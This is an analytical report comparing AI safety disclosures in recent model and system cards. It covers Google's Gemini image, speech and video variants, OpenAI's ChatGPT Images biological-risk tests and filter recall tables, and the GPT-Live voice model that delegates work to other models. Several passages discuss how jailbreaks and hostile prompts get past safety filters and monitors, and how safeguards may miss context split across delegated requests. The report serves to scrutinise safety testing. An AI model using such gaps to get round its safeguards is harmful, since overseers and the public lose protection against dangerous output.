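| Staff tested the model and tried to find weaknesses | The card itself, with more in the Gemini 3 Flash card | Four types of test, no results for this model |
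| Safety policies | The card itself | Six kinds of forbidden content |
| Safeguards | The card itself | A list that includes data filtering and safety filters, without measurements |
| Processing of training data | Gemini 3 Flash card | Information on a model that doesn't draw |
| Acceptable uses | Gemini 3 Flash card | Rules for the parent model |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no critical level | Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Results for a different, larger model |
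| The image model performs similarly to Gemini 3.1 Pro | "Our assessments" | No document named |

The parent model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), describes that model as built on the "reasoning foundation" of Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A reader who wants to know how Google filtered the image model's training images is therefore sent to a text model's card two steps away.

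The verdict on severe risks comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published a week before the image card. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a reasonable choice for an upper limit because Google called it its most advanced model for complex tasks.

The evidence is weakest in the last row of the table, where the inference depends entirely on the claim that the two models perform similarly. Google gave neither a score nor a document to support that claim. The quality tests don't support it either, because they compare the variant only with other image generators. Google did check that popular kinds of picture hadn't become worse since the previous image models. It could have made the same check for safety and published the result in one line, as it did for Veo 3.1 Lite.

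Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image*, from June 2026, describes an image model built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is itself based on Gemini 3 Pro.

### Speech

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) covers a model that takes in continuous sound and video and answers aloud. The outside tests measured its abilities. The model scored 36.1% on a test of long spoken conversations run by Scale AI. On a test of reasoning about audio run by Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, it scored 95.9% when it thought at length and 70.5% when it thought as little as possible. For a test of travel booking, Google used a speech generator to read text prompts aloud, as OpenAI had done for most of its GPT-4o speech tests.

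The Flash Live card reports no safety results like those OpenAI published for GPT-4o in 2024, which covered whether the model kept to its preset voice, refused to identify speakers and refused spoken requests as reliably as written ones. For risks and safeguards, the card refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro, which doesn't generate speech. It also lists "human evaluations" where Google's image cards list human red teaming, although it mentions red teaming in general terms just before that.

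In its conclusion about severe risks, Google mistakenly omits "Live" from the model's name. It is confident that "Gemini 3.1 Flash" is unlikely to reach a critical level, but its list has no card for a model with that name. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a card for a text model, has a similar error. Its entry on acceptable use concerns Gemini 3.7 Flash and refers readers to that model's card. These look like copying mistakes and probably don't affect the verdicts, but they suggest that nobody checked the reused text closely.

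References between the Flash cards can also form long chains. For known limitations, the Gemini 3.8 Flash card refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which refers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which refers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The verdict in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) is based on two models, one of which is Gemini 3.7 Flash.

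Cards can also change after other documents refer to them. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* warned that the translator's voice might "change gender" during a session. The August version still warns that voices may shift but no longer mentions gender. Google may have fixed the fault, but the card has no change log like the one OpenAI keeps for GPT-6 Astra. Claims that other documents take from a card are harder to check if the card can change without notice.

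### Gemini Omni Flash, a model between the two kinds

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a video model that combines "Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". Users can edit a video by describing the change in conversation. Google names no parent model, so the card could have been as self-contained as the early Veo cards. It gives more detail on red teaming than the Gemini audio cards, including the use of automated attacks and testers from outside the development team.

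The Omni Flash card has no section on the Frontier Safety Framework and no finding on weapons or cyberattacks. A passage on Google's general approach to safety links to the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, but the card doesn't claim that the report's results apply to Omni Flash. Its treatment of severe risks is the least clear in any of these cards, because it gives no conclusion that readers could check, not even one carried over from another model.

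Google was more open about speech, disclosing that Omni Flash could change what people say in an existing video. Google said it was restricting this ability while it worked out how to offer it safely, and a restriction is a stronger safeguard than a watermark.

Google released the model in the Gemini app and on YouTube, but postponed its results on video quality, editing and image generation until it offered the model to developers. The May card lists audio input, but the developer version doesn't support it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*.

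### Why the cards are short

Google attributes the brevity of its model cards to their limited purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that cards provide "essential information" and that technical reports, which resemble academic papers, contain the details. This explains the short cards for Gemini 2.5 and Veo 3, which have such reports, but not those for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Flash Live, which refer to other cards but to no technical report.

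Google also reviews models and products separately. *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes one forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and further reviews for the applications that use them. The Veo cards mention extra safety tests for each application. A model card may therefore leave out much of the testing of filters, which OpenAI includes when it reports on ChatGPT's image generator as a whole. Customers can't learn from Google's cards how often a forbidden picture gets through, though Google may well have run equally good tests.

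With Gemini 3 Pro, Google promised more "essential information" than in earlier cards, which it hoped would help developers build responsibly. It didn't provide more information about safety results for the image and audio variants.

Outside criticism of the Omni Flash launch focused on missing detail. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* listed what Google hadn't disclosed, including how the design differed from Veo 3, how the model scored against earlier and competing models, and when speech editing would arrive. It described SynthID and a sign-up process for avatars as Google's formal answer to questions about consent and provenance. The May card covers the watermark but doesn't mention avatars. Google's only answer on the missing scores was the card's existing promise to publish them when developers got access. Google updated the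 card on August 27.

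## Biological-risk testing of ChatGPT Images (2026)

Google judged the severe risks of its Gemini image generators from tests of text models, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4o's image generator in the March 2025 footnote. In 2026, OpenAI began testing what its image generators themselves could convey about dangerous biology. It used very different methods in April and September, and only the April test produced a worrying result.

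### An expert examines the diagrams

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026. The model has more world knowledge than earlier versions and is better at rendering dense text and fine detail. Its thinking mode reasons about a request before drawing, searches the web and can make several pictures from one prompt. Search gives it access to information from after its December 2025 knowledge cutoff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

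These abilities let the model make good infographics, including on subjects OpenAI doesn't want it to explain. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the picture accurate enough that it might give a novice real help.

The High threshold in biology concerns novice uplift. OpenAI didn't declare that Images 2.0 had reached High, but it applied safeguards as if the model had.

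OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts or pictures, and it's unclear whether the test covered thinking mode or whether the model's refusals were turned off. OpenAI mentions only one expert and doesn't mention any attempt to follow the diagrams in a laboratory. These gaps matter less than they would if the result had been reassuring, because a few accurate pictures are enough to show that a model can make them. If the expert overrated the pictures, the main consequence was some unnecessary filtering.

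OpenAI would have missed this risk if it had kept applying GPT-4o's Low rating to each new image generator. The test doesn't show that the 2025 footnote was wrong, though, because GPT-4o was a much weaker model.

OpenAI could also have asked the expert to compare each diagram with a written answer containing the same facts, to learn how much of the help came from the drawing. The safeguards would have been sensible whatever the result, because a text-only filter can't check a finished picture.

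### Filters for dangerous diagrams

OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images. A reasoning model applies it to all of the image generator's inputs and outputs, and stops the process if it finds a violation. Checking uploads matters because a user could upload an existing diagram and ask for small corrections.

To test this monitor, OpenAI collected 772 images in the relevant risk category. It found that the monitor's recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its similar text filters, but gave no figures for either. The set was large enough for a fairly exact figure. If the monitor caught 90% of 772 dangerous images, for example, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

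The precision result is also hard to interpret because readers don't know how many harmless images were tested or how similar they were to the dangerous ones. OpenAI must have included some harmless images among the 772, or used others that it didn't mention, because if every image were forbidden, every alarm would be correct and precision would be 100% however strict the monitor was. If the harmless images were as easy to distinguish as pictures of cats, a monitor with high precision may still block legitimate biology material, such as a teacher's worksheet.

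False alarms matter because OpenAI checks every image. By September, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). At that volume, wrongly blocking one image in 10,000 would stop about 300,000 a week.

Blocking individual images can't catch someone who collects harmless-looking diagrams over many conversations, so OpenAI relies on a slower review by human staff and by reasoning models with strong biological knowledge. These reviewers also receive the image monitor's findings, and OpenAI may suspend accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

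### The safety results for Images 2.0

OpenAI also tested the whole safety stack on adversarial prompts covering every category of forbidden content, such as violence and sex. These are the most detailed results OpenAI published on how the stack works, though they aren't specific to biology.

OpenAI let the model generate an image for each prompt and had an automated grader judge whether the image broke OpenAI's rules, using the consensus of 10 judgments. It then measured each filter's recall, the share of forbidden images the filter would have caught. One filter checks the request before generation, and the other is the monitor that checks images. OpenAI used the same 3,112 prompts in both modes, but repeated prompts in thinking mode because the first run produced too few forbidden images to measure recall well.

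| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7% of all images) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3% of forbidden images) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
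| Safe results | 3,085 (99.1% of all images) | 6,886 (99.2% of all images) |

The filters missed a forbidden image about three times as often in thinking mode, yet the share of safe results is almost the same. This is because OpenAI counts an image as a safe result if it was harmless to begin with or if a filter caught it. The share that would reach users is therefore the share of forbidden images multiplied by the share of those that the filters missed:

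- Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = about 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = about 0.84%

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many forbidden images per prompt, which almost exactly offset the filters' lower recall. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn hostile requests into safe ones, so a request for a gory battle, for instance, might produce a battle without the gore.

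The two checks also mostly missed different images. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 forbidden images that the image check missed, or 69%, which isn't far below the 77% it caught of all forbidden images. In thinking mode, it caught 49 of the 107 that the image check missed, or 46%, compared with 48% overall.

### Why was recall lower in thinking mode?

OpenAI discusses why thinking mode produced fewer forbidden images, but not why the filters caught a smaller share of them. The drop from 96.1% to 87.5% is unlikely to be due to chance, but because prompts were repeated, the measurement is less certain than one based on 464 separate cases. A single prompt that repeatedly got past the filters could account for several of the 58 misses.

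The filters may work less well on pictures from thinking mode. The model can add details from the web or from its own reasoning, so a picture may contain something that wasn't in the user's request. These pictures may also be more complicated and harder to judge.

The other possibility is that the filters are equally good in both modes but get harder cases in thinking mode. If the model handles the obvious requests safely, those left are mainly ones whose harm is hard for both the model and the filters to detect. Suppose 90 of 100 hostile requests are obvious and 10 are subtle, and the filters catch all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones, for a total of 95. If the model then handles 80 of the obvious requests safely by itself, the filters catch 15 of the remaining 20. Their recall falls from 95% to 75%, but the same five images get through.

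OpenAI's figures look a lot like this example. Scaling the thinking-mode results down to 3,112 images makes the two modes easier to compare.

| Per 3,112 images | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 685 | 208 |
| Caught | 658 | 182 |
| Missed | 27 | 26 |

Thinking mode eliminated about 477 forbidden images, but the number that got past the filters hardly changed. If it had eliminated the same share of easy and hard cases, and the filters had worked as well as before, only about eight images would have got past them.

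The prompt check's results also support the second explanation. If the check receives the user's original prompts, its inputs were the same in both modes and its decisions should have been too. Its fall from 77% to 48% would then mostly reflect which prompts still led to forbidden images. This argument fails if the check receives the thinking model's rewrites instead, and OpenAI doesn't specify which version it uses. The image check could also have become weaker, because it received different images.

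Harder cases therefore probably explain much of the drop, but the published totals don't rule out weaker filters. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing how often the filters caught each mode's images, using only prompts that produced a forbidden image in both modes.

The answer affects how much protection remains when someone bypasses the model's own safeguards. If thinking mode only leaves the filters with harder cases, a new jailbreak would bring back the obvious ones, and the filters would catch nearly all of them. If the filters are weaker on thinking mode's pictures, many more would get through. Either way, the 99% figure depends on how the model responds to this set of prompts, and recall is a better measure of the protection that remains when the model fails.

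Another limit of the test is that the grader and the image monitor could both miss the same forbidden image, which would then count as harmless. OpenAI also did not report how often the filters wrongly flagged acceptable images, though it could have measured this on the 2,427 acceptable images the test produced in standard mode. It had measured needless refusals for GPT-4o's image generator the year before.

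### Text questions answered in a picture

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released on September 8, 2026, OpenAI adapted existing biology and cybersecurity tests for language models:

1. Give the image generator a task from a text test.
2. Tell it to make a picture that contains both its reasoning, in a visible scratchpad, and a final answer.
3. Ignore everything in the picture except the final answer.
4. Grade that answer by the original test's criteria.

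OpenAI tested two models, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Sunburst. It recommends Flare to developers for most uses, while Sunburst takes longer but gives more control over detailed edits. Neither reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

The method has advantages over asking an expert for an opinion. The questions have known grading standards, so OpenAI can repeat the test on each new model. It can also give the same questions to a text model to measure how much knowledge is lost when the answer has to be drawn. The test also evaluates the image generator directly instead of relying on a text model's results.

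In September, OpenAI also extended testing to cybersecurity. It had dismissed this risk in April, arguing that image models can't create and run code, but now kept that argument only for self-improvement. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have adapted its main cybersecurity tests, which require a model to run tools and react to the results. An image model can answer a question about a software flaw in a single picture, but it can't explore a network that way. The verdict that the model falls below High is still easy to believe, because reaching High requires a model to automate that kind of work.

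### What the method can miss

A correct final answer gets the same score whether it appears in an unreadable layout or an excellent diagram. The test measures whether the model can write facts in a picture. The main reason to worry about image output is that a drawing might explain a procedure better than words would, and the test doesn't measure that. The expert in April did look at the whole image.

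OpenAI also ignores the scratchpad, where a model could give a useful explanation before reaching a wrong conclusion. Reasoning in a text test usually matters only as a way to reach the answer, but when the reasoning is part of a picture, the user would see it along with the answer.

The scores may understate what the model knows, because it can get an answer wrong by misspelling a word or running out of space. Language models can often write many pages of reasoning before they answer, but a picture has room for much less. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it read text questions aloud to GPT-4o, because a bad recording could cause a wrong answer. OpenAI could have estimated how much rendering errors lowered the scores by giving the model easy questions with equally long answers and counting how many it rendered correctly.

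How serious this is depends on the questions, and OpenAI didn't name the tests it adapted. Its October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists some candidates, including a virology test in which the model selects several answers from a list and an open-ended test on laboratory protocols. A virology answer could fit in a small box, but a protocol answer could need several sentences of small, exact text.

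In ChatGPT, a language model can also supply the facts for the image generator to arrange. For Images 2.0, thinking mode added web search. The September test covers "the model", with no reported results for search or help from a language model, so its result may not apply to the complete product. The language model's own biological safeguards reduce this concern but don't remove it, because the request for a diagram may look different from the request for the facts.

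Finally, the test starts with a written task, but a novice might instead upload a photograph of an experiment and ask the model to mark what is wrong. This use is realistic because Images 2.5 is better than its predecessor at making precise edits without changing the rest of a picture.

### A lower result for a better model

OpenAI promoted Images 2.5 as more accurate than earlier versions at depicting real-world information. Yet it scored below High on the new test, while the expert had found that the older model might give a novice uplift. These results are compatible because a model may draw a few helpful diagrams on one subject but still fall below the High threshold on a broad test.

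But the results can't show that the newer model is less dangerous either. OpenAI didn't report the September test for Images 2.0 or the April expert review for Images 2.5. The simplest way to compare them would have been to repeat the review with the same prompts and, if possible, the same expert. OpenAI also didn't publish the scores, so readers can't tell whether the two new models were far below the threshold or just under it.

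OpenAI seems to have recognized that the result wasn't enough to justify relaxing its protections. After retesting the ability, it kept its response to the earlier finding, the safeguards for a model with High biological capability, and called this approach precautionary. This was a good decision because the policy and monitor already existed, and removing them would have made safety depend on a new test with several known weaknesses.

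OpenAI tested the monitor again for Images 2.5 and again found it comparable to the filters for text. This time it didn't give the number of images.

### The filters in Images 2.5

The September card improved on the April one by testing the new models and Images 2.0 on the same hostile prompts. The last row of this table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Result | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
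|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Forbidden image, blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Forbidden image, shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Share of forbidden images blocked | 93.4% | 95.3% | 93.2% |

Both new models produced more harmless images than Images 2.0. These differences were statistically significant, but the differences in forbidden images shown to users were not. OpenAI notes this beneath the table, which is more careful than anything in the April card.

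Images 2.0 looks worse here than it did in April, when 0.87% of standard-mode images were forbidden and got past both filters. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the filters in the meantime, which is a good reason not to compare scores from different cards. The new baseline is much closer to April's standard-mode results than to its thinking-mode results, and OpenAI gives no separate thinking-mode results for September, so the cause of the lower recall remains unclear.

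In the September card's breakdown by subject, violent and nonviolent wrongdoing was the only category where both new models showed more forbidden images than Images 2.0, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, compared with 2.45%. These percentages match seven, eight and six images from 245 prompts, so the increase could easily be chance. The improvement on extremism, from 2.56% to zero, is just as uncertain because it fits a change from one image to none in a set of 39.

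### Images 2.6 and animation

The next version came less than two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on November 4, promises 50% faster generation, more precise editing and animated GIFs. It also reports that people were making 4 billion images a week by then. On its Deployment Safety Hub, OpenAI lists a separate system card covering the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance.

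Animation matters most for biological risk because it can show a technique that is hard to follow in a still image. A test that grades one written answer can't measure this. An expert would need to watch the animation, as the expert in April looked at diagrams. The monitor would need to check how the frames fit together, because each frame might look harmless even if the sequence is instructive.

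### Tracing the documents back to 2025

The Images 2.5 card says the model's safety stack has the same foundations as Images 2.0's. The Images 2.0 card uses almost the same words about version 1.5, and also mentions the original GPT-4o image generator, which OpenAI now calls version 1.0.

| Version | Date | OpenAI's document | Evidence on biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation | March 25, 2025 | Addendum | GPT-4o's earlier tests, none reported with image output |
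| Images 1.5 | December 16, 2025 | Launch post | None cited in the Images 2.0 card |
| Images 2.0 | April 21, 2026 | System card | Expert review of pictures |
| Images 2.5 | September 8, 2026 | System card | Text tests answered in pictures |

The Images 2.0 card links to the 2025 addendum for the original generator but only to a launch post for version 1.5, so OpenAI may not have published a system card for that version. The Estonian edition of the post, OpenAI's *Uus ChatGPT Images on kohal* (2025), presents a new flagship image model that works up to four times as fast and can edit a photograph while keeping people's appearance intact. This editing ability also makes it easier to alter someone's photograph convincingly, so an addendum with test results would have been useful.

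In April 2026, OpenAI didn't compare Images 2.0 with version 1.5 in its safety tests either, so the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't show whether the filters improved between versions 1.5 and 2.0. Comparing their scores with those in OpenAI's 2025 addendum wouldn't help, because OpenAI has since changed how it judges images. It used to check more mechanically whether an image fell into a forbidden category, and now gives more weight to the harm the image could do, so a higher safety score could reflect better filters, looser rules or both.

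The phrase "the same foundations" can also obscure substantial changes. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used specialized classifiers to check requests before generation. For Images 2.5, it described that step as policy checks by a language model, and added a combined analysis of prompts and uploaded images to detect malicious edits. OpenAI retested the complete stack for both versions, so its overall safety scores don't depend on the earlier documents. Understanding the biological safeguards for Images 2.5 still requires the April card, which contains the expert's finding that led OpenAI to introduce them.

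## GPT-Live, a voice model that hands work to other models (2026)

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with two voice models, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. Willison (2026) pointed out that Advanced Voice Mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, so the new system card also includes a new test of that older generation.

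Both models are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* compares this to a telephone call and the older approach to a walkie-talkie. Advanced Voice Mode waited for silence before it answered and could mistake a short pause for the end of a sentence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new models decide many times per second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or use a tool.

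They also delegate harder work:

1. The voice model hears a request that needs a web search, careful reasoning or several steps of work.
2. It passes the task to a text model, which at launch was a version of GPT-5.5.
3. It keeps talking with the user while the text model works.
4. It brings the result back into the conversation.

Paying users can choose how much thinking happens in the background. The "Instant" setting uses GPT-5.5 Instant, while "Medium" and "High" use GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-Live-1 mini uses only GPT-5.5 Instant.

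Delegation makes the product much more capable. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 on its High setting scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of expert-level biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7%. GPT-Live had a GPT-5.5 model in the background for these tests, so the scores don't measure how much the voice model knows by itself.

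### New tests for speech

OpenAI created two sets of safety tests for the launch and ran both with delegation switched on, as in the product. One set used recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations. The other used difficult prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech.

| Category | Real recordings: Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
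|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

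The mini model followed a similar pattern. Its score for illicit behavior on real recordings rose from 0.60 to 0.94, and its score for mental health on synthetic speech rose from 0.47 to 0.81.

OpenAI doesn't define the score in the GPT-Live card. It is probably not_unsafe, the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's rules, which is the main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*. OpenAI published no matching figure for needless refusals, although it published one for GPT-4o's speech in 2024, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more harmless requests.

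OpenAI also leaves it slightly unclear whether the models in the test with real recordings received the audio or a transcript. It writes that it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then graded it. If the model received only the transcript, the test left out background noise and tone of voice. But OpenAI calls the test "voice-native", so it is more likely that the model received the audio and the transcript was for the grader.

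### Cases chosen because the old model did badly

OpenAI built the tests around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode was "not yet giving ideal responses", and it warns that the scores don't reflect how often problems occur in everyday use. For example, an illicit-behavior score of 0.74 doesn't mean that about a quarter of everyday conversations about illicit behavior go wrong.

Choosing cases this way can also make the new model look better than it is. Suppose two models are equally good, and each gives a bad answer to one prompt in 10 at random. If testers collect 100 prompts on which the old model failed, the new model will answer about 90 of them well, but so would the old model if they ran it again. Advanced Voice Mode's scores of up to 0.96 suggest that OpenAI did run it again, or that many of its "not ideal" answers were still acceptable.

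Even so, the improvement on illicit behavior is probably real. The score rose even more on the synthetic prompts, from 0.63 to 0.97. OpenAI wrote those prompts to target areas where it expected its models to do badly, without having to pick out individual failures from past conversations.

A test based on an old model's weaknesses can miss new ones. GPT-Live says "mhmm" and "yeah" to signal that it is listening. If a user is describing a delusion, a well-timed "yeah" could sound like agreement. Advanced Voice Mode spoke only after the user had finished, so its past failures are unlikely to include this problem.

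The emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, even though the choice of cases should, if anything, have favored GPT-Live-1. OpenAI reports that the difference isn't statistically significant. But a six-point drop would normally be significant with about 270 or more cases per model, so the test probably used fewer and could easily have missed a real decline. That possibility is worth taking seriously because OpenAI had designed GPT-Live to be "refreshingly easy to talk to". OpenAI promised to monitor emotional reliance after the launch.

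### Did safety carry over from text to speech?

In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4o the same requests in writing and in speech, and the safety scores differed by no more than two percentage points. The 2026 card compares new voice models with old ones instead of comparing speech with text. This measures progress over time, but not how much safety a model loses when people talk to it.

OpenAI nevertheless took the synthetic results as a sign that "safety training is transferring" for clear, deliberately constructed risks. That may be right, but the results could also come from GPT-Live's voice-specific safety training, or from GPT-5.5, which may have done the work behind some of the answers. OpenAI could have separated these effects by playing the same recordings to GPT-Live with delegation turned off, and by giving the transcripts directly to GPT-5.5.

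In 2024, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers to at least 93% of spoken requests. On the 2026 synthetic prompts, the older model, Advanced Voice Mode, did so for only 57% of those about mental health, 61% about gore and 63% about illicit behavior. This drop doesn't show that the voice mode became less safe, because the prompts were harder and OpenAI had probably changed both the model and its rules in the meantime. But it does show that the 2024 result was a poor guide to difficult requests, since a model can score equally well in text and speech on an easy test and still do badly in speech on a hard one.

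Results also differed between the two new test sets. GPT-Live-1 improved more on synthetic speech than on real recordings in all six categories the sets share, and for emotional reliance it got worse on the real recordings. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing the model toward an unsafe answer. The gap may also arise because OpenAI generated the synthetic prompts from its own safety policies, and a model trained to follow those policies may have seen similar examples. The real recordings deserve more weight for a problem like emotional reliance, which develops over many exchanges.

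OpenAI also used internal and external red teamers, who worked in several languages with the product's filters switched off. They began with a version that had no safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. They tested scams, impersonation, speaker identification, distorted audio and voices that sounded like children. OpenAI concluded that the model already followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation by default, and concentrated on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. It calls its fixes "robust" but gives no numbers from any of the rounds, including for poor audio, which it had warned about in 2024.

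### A verdict on the voice model alone

The Safety Advisory Group judged that neither GPT-Live model could "plausibly be considered High" in any tracked category of catastrophic risk "when operating without delegation". The "plausibly" wording resembles the Preparedness Framework's rule for deciding whether a new product needs an assessment. The judgment excludes delegation, which raised the GPQA score substantially.

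| Category | Reason for the verdict on the voice model | Protection for delegated work |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | None given | Safeguards of the model that does the work, plus monitoring of the call |
| Cybersecurity | Few tools of its own, and no ability to run code | Safeguards of the model that does the work |
| Self-improvement | Less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, so no tests | Not mentioned |

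For biology, OpenAI describes only safeguards. It presumably relied on the voice model being much weaker than its text models, but it published no biology or general science score for the voice model alone. The verdict is easy to believe if the voice model alone performs similarly to Advanced Voice Mode, which got fewer than half of the GPQA questions right, but a published score would be better evidence.

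OpenAI added monitors that can interrupt or end a call when they detect a potentially harmful conversation, and it can act against the accounts of people who repeatedly misuse the model. It designed the whole safety stack to be "on par" with the one for text, but this is a goal, not a measured result. Speech makes the goal harder to reach because GPT-Live's filters check the conversation as it unfolds, whereas a filter can check a written answer or a picture before the user sees it. A user may therefore hear part of a dangerous answer before the filter reacts, and a useful test would measure how much.

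The cybersecurity argument is stronger, because a model that can't run code can't scan a network or test an exploit, whatever it knows. The argument holds only while the model's tools stay limited, so OpenAI's promise to reassess before adding more tools matters.

The self-improvement argument uses GPT-5.5 Thinking as an upper limit. This works only if GPT-5.5 Thinking is itself below High in this category, which OpenAI doesn't state in the card. The comparison also relies on general intelligence tests, which don't measure AI research directly. But a voice model that can't run code is a poor substitute for a research engineer, so a serious error is unlikely.

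### Who tested the combination?

OpenAI tested the voice model and GPT-5.5 together on forbidden content, science questions and web research, but the card reports no test of the pair for severe risk. OpenAI judged the voice model's severe risks separately and relied on GPT-5.5's safeguards for anything the voice model delegates.

This differs from the inherited claims in earlier addenda. For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI reused a finding that the model was not dangerous enough to need special safeguards, whereas for GPT-Live it accepts that the model doing the work may be dangerous and relies on that model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* describes these safeguards as the company's strongest so far.

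There is a good case for this approach. Anyone who can ask GPT-5.5 a question through GPT-Live could also type it into ChatGPT, so the voice model gives an attacker no new source of knowledge. If GPT-5.5's filters receive the same words in both cases, they should work equally well.

But the two models may not receive the same words. A user might explain over 10 minutes why they want to grow a certain organism, and the voice model might then ask GPT-5.5 only about the right temperature. The two models share the conversation's context, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, which should help, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether the safeguards examine all of it. The voice model also decides when to delegate. If it answers a question itself, GPT-5.5's safeguards don't apply, leaving only the voice model's training and the call monitors as protection.

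OpenAI could have checked this by reading aloud the dangerous biology requests from its existing text tests and counting how many the voice model answered itself and how many it delegated. It could then have compared how often GPT-5.5's safeguards stopped the delegated requests and the typed originals. Testing spoken help in a laboratory is less urgent than it was for GPT-4o, because GPT-Live launched without live video and couldn't watch anyone work.

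### From GPT-5.5 to a model of the developer's choice

The card describes the pair of models that OpenAI launched in July, but OpenAI said from the start that it would keep switching GPT-Live to newer models for the work it hands off. Each switch replaces one of the two models that were tested. A stronger model may give safer answers, but it may also have more dangerous knowledge and different safeguards.

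On September 10, OpenAI offered GPT-Live-1 to outside developers. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that developers choose the models and tools behind the conversation. They can delegate work to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity, to a cheaper model such as Luna, or to a model from another company.

The July card's reasoning on inherited safeguards doesn't hold for the last option, because OpenAI's argument in biology refers to its own flagship models. If a developer connects another company's model, the delegated work gets that company's safeguards, which could be excellent or nonexistent. The added danger is limited, because the developer could use the same model without GPT-Live. GPT-Live adds a fluent voice, and the new version also works over the telephone. Yelp, the restaurant review company, uses it to take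 reservations and food orders, but a scammer could use the same ability. OpenAI's red teamers had looked at scams in July, but the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion, so putting the model on the phone wouldn't by itself have called for a new assessment.

OpenAI promised to reassess cybersecurity before adding tools. Its September announcement mentions no reassessment, though OpenAI may have done one without announcing it. Read literally, the promise may not have applied, because it concerned tools for the voice models themselves, and in the developer version the background model makes the tool calls. OpenAI's sample code connects GPT-Live-1 to Codex, which reads a folder of code and sends back an answer for the voice model to speak. The sample keeps Codex in a read-only sandbox, but the developer controls that setting. The July argument is still true of the voice model, which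 can't run code, but it describes much less accurately what users can do, because they can reach a coding agent by talking to GPT-Live.

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on October 15, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (凤凰网, 2026). It gave the model its own system card instead of an addendum to the July card. Developers got access on November 19, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (自由時報, 2026). The new version follows instructions better and recognizes letters and numbers more reliably. Better recognition helps when a customer reads out an order number, but it would also help a fraudulent caller take down a bank customer's security code.

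Developers again choose which model receives the delegated work, so no single pairing can represent the whole product. OpenAI can't test every combination, but it could play the same dangerous requests to one voice model paired with several background models and report how much the results vary. It already uses different background models to measure performance. For the September release, it ran customer-service tests with Astra and tests of hesitant, self-correcting speech with Terra.

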